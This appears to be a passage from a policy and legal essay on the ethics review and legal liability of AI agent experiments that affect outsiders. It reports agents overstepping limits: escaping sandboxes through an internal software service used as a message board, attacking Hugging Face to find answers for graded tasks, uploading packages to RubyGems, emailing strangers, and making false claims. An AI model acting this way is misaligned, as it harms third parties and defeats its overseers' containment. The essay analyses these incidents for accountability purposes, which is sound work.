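As a precaution, the team copied ten researchers' home pages into a closed environment so that agents would not bombard the real ones. It also gave the agents an email tool that only simulated sending. In 912 runs with GPT-5, the team counted 192 cases in which an agent contacted a stranger, prepared to do so or collected contact details for the purpose. In one run, an agent that could not download a dataset found the site owner's CV, took an email address from it and wrote to ask for the file, but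 the tool did not send the message.

But the rest of the internet remained open because the team could not afford to copy it. During a trial run, an agent failed to find a file on a researcher's website and read through the researcher's public code instead. It came across a safety test containing questions about biological weapons, and OpenAI blocked the team's account. University administrators and campus security eventually became involved. The team dropped the researcher's website from the study.

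Peer reviewers later prompted Jha and colleagues to check every outgoing connection in the runs where agents had misbehaved. The agents had mostly visited GitHub, Bing and the Internet Archive, and the team found no unauthorised contact with outsiders. The team then released its software with outside connections off by default and its own websites as targets.

The audit is good practice, and other experimenters should copy it. But it came after the runs, when it could have revealed harm but not prevented it. Ethics review at NAACL, a language-technology conference, had the same problem. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, the chairs wrote that they found it hard to make last-minute decisions about finished studies and wanted review to happen while researchers were still designing them. Conference review also misses experiments that nobody submits to a conference, including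 MJ Rathbun's and most of the AI Village's.

### What a host organisation should review

A host organisation can review experiments before they start, and it doesn't have to use the Common Rule's definition to decide which ones to review. Under the rule, university officials may refuse a study that the IRB has approved. They could also require their own review of any agent that can contact people who haven't agreed to take part, or alter something belonging to them. That requirement would have covered the Minnesota patches, the privacy emails and AISI's open network, regardless of the research question in each case.

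The reviewers would need to know what the agent can reach, who will watch it, who can stop it and how the team will find the people it contacts. They would also need someone who understands agents, since many ethics boards have little computing expertise, as *The Menlo Report* acknowledges. If a student's university and a nonprofit both host a project, each should make sure that someone has reviewed it. The Common Rule already makes every institution in a joint study responsible for protecting the subjects.

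The main drawback of review is delay. The NAACL chairs note that IRB approval can take several months, and by then the model a team wanted to test may be out of date. A host could reduce delays by quickly clearing low-risk set-ups, such as an agent that can read public pages but cannot post, send or log in, which would leave more time for riskier ones. The review must also be able to stop a project, which the ethics committee's advice in Zurich could not do.

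### What each safeguard costs in realism

| Safeguard | What it does for strangers | What the experimenter loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated services | Keeps the agent away from them | Human reactions; the agent may also notice that the setting is fake |
| Recipients who have consented | Replaces them with volunteers | The reactions of people who dislike AI or are busy |
| Permission from an organisation's leaders | Gives someone who knows the organisation a chance to refuse or set limits | Little, if the leaders keep the test quiet |
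| Review before the run | Can stop or change a harmful design | Time, and sometimes the study |
| Telling people afterwards | Corrects false beliefs | Almost nothing, because the data already exist |
| Compensation | Repays lost time or money | Nothing, if people learn of it only afterwards |

Simulation is the best starting point when the question is what an agent will do. Without delivering any emails, Jha and colleagues learned that agents write to strangers when they get stuck. AISI's researchers likewise reproduced their agent's attack without involving a real maintainer. But simulated people are a poor guide to what real people will do. *My pitch for the AI Village*, a post on an online forum, points out that agents in the real world can recruit people to help them, which most standard tests do not allow.

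Volunteers can supply much of that help, but they can't show how an unprepared stranger would respond. An experimenter who needs that response is collecting information about the stranger through interaction, in order to study it. That makes the stranger a human subject under the Common Rule's definition, so the experimenter should seek review and either consent or a waiver of consent. If the experiment doesn't need the response, there is little reason to involve a stranger. The agent may still involve strangers by accident, so the experimenter needs monitoring and a plan for telling the people affected.

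Permission from leaders suits tests of an organisation, such as a company's defences or a software project's review process. It works less well for a loose group of volunteers, because a project's founder may have no authority to commit other people's time. The leaders should at least be able to exclude anyone who would object, and should tell everyone about the test once it is over.

Telling people about the experiment afterwards takes so little effort that an experimenter needs a strong reason to skip it. *The Menlo Report* discusses one possible reason, that people might suffer more from learning that researchers deceived them than from the deception itself. That could be true of a fake phishing email that the recipient deleted and forgot, but it is a poor reason for silence when the person may still be relying on a falsehood, as a charity might after reading an invented endorsement.

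Compensation is the safeguard experimenters discuss least. An LWN reader proposed that the Minnesota researchers pay the maintainers for their time. If re-reviewing each of the 435 changes took half an hour, the work came to about 218 hours, or roughly $17,000 at $80 an hour. A research grant could cover that, and an experimenter who had to set the sum aside in advance might have chosen a simulated project instead. The Common Rule does not require experimenters to set money aside. For studies above minimal risk, it requires the consent form to explain whether any compensation is available for an injury, but the form can say that none is, and bystanders do not receive the form.

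## What the law lets a harmed person or a state claim

A bystander who wants compensation for harm from an experiment has to rely on the general law, where the outcome depends on the kind of loss and usually on whether somebody was at fault. A state can ask a court for more than a bystander can. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its test agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

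In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for these tests and put the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the open internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out through an internal service for installing software, which they also used as a message board. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for most of the activity.

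Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Stuck agents began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. Most already had the answer they needed, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so attacking Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

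OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on the board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face estimates that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half of those days.

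Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It later said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the software service until it failed. OpenAI's security team closed some of the holes, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and agents soon had a new message board. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the failure did not know the first board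 existed.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July. OpenAI says its investigators connected its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and then notified Hugging Face. California alleges instead that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

### California's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The suit also covers up to 100 other defendants whom the state can name later. Bonta makes two claims in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

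One claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state stop conduct, such as a factory fouling a town's air, that unreasonably interferes with a right the community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and so endangered anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. He calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable".

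The other claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure sandboxes under robust monitoring, while breaking its own policies. This claim doesn't depend on whether the agents' attack was a nuisance, because a company can mislead its customers about safety even if no accident follows.

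The alleged incidents extend beyond Hugging Face. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that in May and June, agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code library, and made about 17,000 edits to a wiki. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days in May.

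Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. He alleges that the company answered with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

No court has tested any of this. It is also hard to tell from the figure of 80 how many strangers were affected, since an agent can escape its developer's control without leaving the developer's network.

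OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company has published technical and independent reports, has strengthened its safeguards, and will keep working with Bonta's office.

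California Attorney General Rob Bonta takes the view that whoever runs an AI agent answers for what it does. Responding to the idea of a rogue machine, he said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, the latest public step in the case, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

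### What the state could win

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face found in its logs, they would owe $88 million. Counting misleading statements would give another figure.

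The nuisance claim could matter more than the penalty, because an order to make testing safe could cost OpenAI far more than $400,000. Courts disagree about what nuisance law covers. In People v. ConAgra (2017), a California appeal court made former paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes built before 1951, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was hazardous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

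OpenAI's position is worse than Johnson & Johnson's in one respect. OpenAI was itself running the agents when they allegedly entered other people's systems, which is closer to a factory emitting smoke than to a company selling a product. But nuisance requires harm to a shared right, and the July attack mainly hit one company. The RubyGems allegation may fit the doctrine better, because closing registration affects every programmer who wants to join.

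None of the penalties would go to Hugging Face or RubyGems. Restitution returns money to those who paid it, which might help misled OpenAI customers but not a stranger whose server an agent entered. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed them in a special way. Hugging Face could probably show such harm, but an ordinary internet user who only faced the risk could not.

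Private parties who have lost money or property can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four nonprofits sued under it on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX and covers a wider set of incidents, including a false report that an agent allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want court orders. The law does not provide damages, so it is a way to change a company's conduct rather than to repair a loss.

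### Negligence

A person seeking damages will usually start with negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable loss of a kind the law compensates. They can bring the claim against an experimenter, a host organisation or a model developer, and more than one of them may have been careless.

American judges sometimes explain carelessness with a formula from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

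B < P × L

Suppose watching an agent throughout an experiment costs $30,000 and reduces the chance of a $2 million intrusion from 4% to 1%. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $60,000, which is more than its cost, so by this test leaving the agent unwatched is negligent. If the intrusion would cost only $500,000, the same precaution prevents an expected loss of $15,000, and skipping it is reasonable. Courts rarely have such numbers, but they ask whether a cheap precaution would have prevented a serious harm.

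That favours a claim against OpenAI. The company knew that its models could hack, had turned down their safeguards and had received warnings before July. If it broke its own safety policy, that would be evidence of carelessness, though a company's policy doesn't set the legal standard.

Pusateri's point that every laboratory faces this problem gives OpenAI only a limited defence. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still held the owners of these tugs liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Pusateri's point would help OpenAI more if no known precaution could have stopped the attack.

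Claims over experiments often fail because negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued for lost trade. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because they had suffered no injury or property damage. A charity that wastes a week on a false endorsement faces a similar difficulty. Hugging Face has a better case because the agents interfered with its own machines, but it might still have to argue over which of its investigation costs it can recover.

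People who lose money by relying on a false statement can sometimes recover it through a related claim, negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada lost such a claim after its chatbot misled a passenger. The airline owed him a duty of care partly because he was its customer. A charity that receives an unexpected email from an agent has no such relationship with the experimenter.

### Employers and agents

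If a salaried researcher negligently releases an agent in the course of her work, her university or company will probably have to pay under vicarious liability, even if the institution itself was careful. This helps the person harmed, because an institution usually has more money and insurance than a researcher. Vicarious liability doesn't help against a hobbyist with no employer, and it may not cover a student who is not an employee.

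Schneier and Sanders want to go further and treat the AI agent itself like a human representative, which current American law does not clearly do. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under that approach, the claimant normally still has to prove that the operator was at fault.

The two approaches give different results for a careful operator. Suppose a company takes every reasonable precaution, but its agent unexpectedly breaks into a supplier's network to finish a task. If a court treats the agent as an instrument, the company may owe nothing because it was not negligent. If the court treats the agent like an employee, the company must pay even though it was careful, as long as the break-in was part of the agent's job.

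Deciding which of the agents' actions were part of their job would be awkward. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but only inside the test. An employee who broke into another company to find the answers to a work exercise would be serving the employer's purpose by a forbidden method, and courts often hold employers liable for that. An employer usually escapes liability only when the employee was pursuing their own purposes. Some of OpenAI's agents drifted from their tasks into helping what they called a "swarm", but it would be strange if OpenAI owed less because its agents had strayed further from its instructions.

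### Defamation

Defamation is the main claim for someone whose reputation an agent has attacked. In the United States, the claimant has to show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact to somebody else and was at fault. A private person usually has to show only carelessness, while a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

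That rule gives operators an incentive not to read what their agents write. MJ Rathbun's operator denied having read the attack on Shambaugh before the agent posted it, and a person who has not read a statement can't easily have doubted it. If a court classed Shambaugh as a public figure in debates about open-source software, not having read the attack might become a defence. The Supreme Court has held that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing disregard of it, but an operator who never looks may not be deliberately avoiding the truth.

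The content of the post is another obstacle, because American courts tend to treat an accusation of prejudice as opinion, which cannot be defamatory unless it implies false facts. Shambaugh would need to point to particular claims about what he had done. In England he would not have to prove fault, but he would have to show that the post had caused or was likely to cause serious harm to his reputation.

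The operator left the post up for six days, which might help the target's claim. In Hellar v. Bianco (1952), someone wrote a defamatory message about a woman on the toilet wall of a California bar. Her husband demanded its removal, and the bartender said he would get to it when he had time. An appeal court held that a jury could treat leaving the message up as publishing it again. An operator who learns what an agent has posted on a blog they control and leaves it up is in much the same position as the bar, and can no longer claim not to have known about the post.

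The model's developer is harder to hold liable. In Walters v. OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim. Readers of an agent's blog may see no such warning. But when the agent belongs to someone else, the developer can also argue that it neither chose the subject nor published the post.

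A false statement about a person or organisation is defamatory only if it tends to lower other people's opinion of them. The AI Village's agents falsely claimed that Heifer had validated their benefits tool, which does not obviously harm Heifer's reputation. A charity in its position might have other claims over the use of its name, but the laws behind those claims mostly concern trade.

### Product liability

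Strict liability for defective products generally protects bystanders as well as buyers. It is the most promising way for someone harmed by an experiment to hold a model developer liable without proving what its engineers knew.

Claimants in the United States are already bringing product liability claims against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines design-defect and failure-to-warn claims with negligence. Florida also included strict liability when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). American courts developed product liability for goods that a business supplies to others, so it fits an internal research model poorly. ChatGPT is sold to the public, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was not.

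That makes it important to describe the model correctly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which conflicts with OpenAI's description. An agent's escape from a test is not a product release in the ordinary sense.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. It covers only products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not apply to any of the main cases, which came earlier. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

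An experimental model that never leaves the laboratory will therefore usually fall outside the directive. The term "putting into service" could complicate this, because it includes a product's first use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody has sold it. A company that ran an unreleased model in Europe for its own business might meet that definition, but one that ran a test in California probably would not.

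Even for a released model, only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss or corruption of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are excluded. Hugging Face therefore could not claim, and Shambaugh could not claim for harm to his reputation.

### Computer misuse

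To sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company in Hugging Face's position would usually have to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Investigating a large intrusion would easily cost more than that, but intent would be much harder to prove.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, as saying that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose, it would probably be a crime under the Act and eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. But nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". That would be strong evidence of intent if a human intruder had written it, but the law has no settled way to attribute a model's reasoning to the company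 running it.

OpenAI's warnings show that staff knew agents could reach the internet, which is strong evidence of carelessness. The warnings alone don't show that its later conduct was deliberate, because knowing that an agent might break into something is different from intending it to break into a particular company.

The Act also bars suits for negligent software design, so a victim cannot use it to sue a developer just for training a model badly. California's computer crime law lets owners sue without proving $5,000 in losses, but it requires knowing access.

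### Personal data and spam

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can help people when an experiment gathers or publishes information about them. It places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The controller will usually be the experimenter or the host organisation. A person can ask the controller to correct or erase inaccurate data, and can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but must prove some actual harm.

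The GDPR is much better suited to an experiment like the Zurich one, which guessed people's political orientation, than to a single email. It has special rules for research and exempts purely personal activities, but that exemption does not cover publishing accusations on the public internet. Its reach also depends on geography, so it normally does not apply to an American hobbyist whose agent writes about another American.

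The United States has no general equivalent. California's privacy law binds only certain businesses and lets people sue mainly over data breaches. After a hack, a customer whose sensitive details were stolen may be able to sue the company that failed to protect them but not, under the same law, the company whose agents took them.

American spam law gives strangers even less. The CAN-SPAM Act requires senders of commercial email to identify themselves honestly and to let people opt out. An email is commercial if its primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service, so the Act's main rules don't cover a thank-you note or, probably, an email about a free benefits tool. Only regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the Act, not ordinary recipients. California lets recipients sue over some deceptive emails, but only if they are advertisements.

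British rules on unsolicited email cover direct marketing, which the regulator takes to include promoting a nonprofit's aims, so they might apply to an agent campaigning for a cause. A plain thank-you email would be hard to call marketing.

Intel v. Hamidi (2003) suggests how American courts would treat email that annoys without deceiving. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticizing the company to up to 35,000 of its employees. Intel sued him for interfering with its computers, citing the time its staff had lost. California's Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi because the messages had not damaged the computers or stopped them from working properly.

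### Three harms compared

The table assumes that the thank-you email is accurate and polite, that the post falsely accuses a named private person, and that the agent tries to put malicious code into a public software project.

| Route | Thank-you email | Defamatory post | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Fails; annoyance is not enough | Possible, but defamation fits better | Strong if the code does damage; fails if the maintainer refuses it |
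| Vicarious liability | Fails; there is no wrong to pass on | Reaches the employer of an operator who is at fault | Reaches the employer of a careless experimenter, if there was damage |
| Defamation | Fails | Best route; the operator's fault and identity are the obstacles | Only if the agent also makes false accusations |
| Product liability | Fails | Fails; it doesn't cover reputation | Possible against the developer of a released model; little use to a business in Europe |
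| Computer misuse | Fails | Fails | Fits the harm, but intent is hard to prove |
| Data protection | In Europe, perhaps a complaint about using the address | In Europe, possible correction, erasure and compensation | Weak, unless the code exposes personal data |
| Spam law | Fails in the United States | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Rob Pike would therefore have almost no chance of winning money for his unwanted email. This seems right, since a lawsuit would be far more trouble for everyone than the email was, but it leaves no legal way to deal with thousands of such emails from thousands of operators.

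The malicious code column is more troubling. The maintainer in the AISI incident lost his best claim for damages by refusing the code. If he had carelessly accepted it, the experimenter might have owed large damages. When liability depends on damage, the experimenter benefits from a stranger's vigilance, and the stranger isn't compensated for the time it took.

### How regulation treats research

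Regulators can act before any damage occurs, but the rules often exempt research. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. This second exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", so it doesn't exempt a company that tries an unfinished system on the public.

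The Act's detailed rules for such tests apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. They require an approved testing plan, informed consent from participants, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can normally last six months and be extended once for another six. The provider remains liable under ordinary law for any damage. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

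These rules would do little for the strangers in most agent experiments. An agent that writes thank-you notes or fixes code is probably not high-risk. The Act also defines a test subject as someone who participates in the test, so, like the research ethics rules, it leaves out the maintainer who finds malicious code in his inbox.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. KQED reported in July that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify. The law covers loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm only if it is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. The attack caused no deaths or injuries, and its damage was below the catastrophic threshold.

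SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. KQED reported that this exclusion applied to OpenAI's test. A lawyer could dispute that, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of its own staff. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

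SB 53's definitions help explain why Bonta relied on nuisance and unfair competition law instead of a law written for AI. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought it was strong but that the work was not done. Even a perfect reporting law would not cover Hugging Face's costs, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would deal with compensation more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim would not have to prove that someone at the company wanted the break-in. How much it would help victims would depend on details such as whether it covers unreleased models and whether a developer that took every reasonable precaution would still have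 to pay.

### Whether experimenters should pay without fault

The law already imposes strict liability for some dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The rule goes back to Rylands v. Fletcher (1868), in which the owner of a new reservoir had to pay after its water burst into a neighbour's mine, although he had not been personally careless. When deciding whether an activity qualifies, American courts consider, among other things, how serious the risk is, whether reasonable care can remove it, how common the activity is and how much the community gains from it.

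Running a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off has some of those features. Few organisations do it, the possible harm is large, and strangers get no direct benefit. OpenAI's defence is that every major laboratory has the problem and none can reliably prevent it. If that is true, it supports the argument, because reasonable care does not remove the risk. But testing the model with no route to the internet would remove most of the risk, which suggests that the fault is poor containment and that negligence law can deal with it.

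The economist Steven Shavell gave a more general argument for strict liability in 1980. Negligence law encourages people to be careful, but once they are careful enough, they owe no damages, however often they repeat the activity. Strict liability makes them pay for the harm that care does not prevent, so they also consider whether to engage in the activity at all.

Critics reply that safety testing differs from blasting because much of its benefit goes to other people. The invented figures below show how both arguments can be right. Each test costs $20,000 to run carefully and still leaves an expected harm to strangers of $90,000.

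| | Test A: only the experimenter learns | Test B: published findings also help others |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the experimenter | 100 | 100 |
| Gain to everyone else | 0 | 50 |
| Cost of care plus expected harm | 110 | 110 |
| Net result for society | −10 | +40 |
| Experimenter's result under negligence | +80 | +80 |
| Experimenter's result under strict liability | −10 | −10 |

Under negligence, the experimenter runs both tests, even though Test A does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the experimenter runs neither, so society loses the benefit of Test B. A government that wanted Test B could pay the experimenter a little over $10,000 to run it, or cover part of the insurance. Harmed strangers would still receive compensation, and the people who benefit from the findings would pay for the risk.

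Strict liability, which makes a tester pay for accidents even when it was careful, is most likely to discourage outside evaluators. A developer would still have a reason to test its own model, because catching a fault before release can prevent later lawsuits. A nonprofit evaluator has no sales to protect, and one large claim could close it. Making the developer or a public fund pay for accidents in approved outside tests would protect such groups, but they should still be able to lose that protection for carelessness, such as leaving a run unwatched. If AISI, a government body, were strictly liable, taxpayers would bear the loss instead of the stranger who was harmed. That seems fairer, because AISI tests models for taxpayers' benefit.

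Strict liability could also discourage experimenters from reporting accidents, because a company that must pay for every incident it discloses has a reason to disclose fewer. This matters given California's allegation about 80 incidents and 27 disclosures. A law could reduce the temptation by penalizing concealment heavily and not penalizing accidents that the company reports promptly. The company would owe compensation either way, because a victim's costs are the same whether or not the company was honest.

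The argument that strict liability deters useful research is much weaker when a closed test would answer the same question. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, and it did not need Hugging Face's systems to find out. If strict liability had made OpenAI spend more on containment, the research would have lost little. The case for an exemption is stronger when a test needs the live internet, and an experimenter who asks for an exemption should have to explain why the test needs it.

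No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. In their complaint, the four nonprofits cite a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Losses like Hugging Face's are far smaller, and an experimenter could insure against them before starting. If a test could cause a loss that no company or insurer could pay, a promise of compensation gives strangers little protection, and the state would need the power to stop the test.
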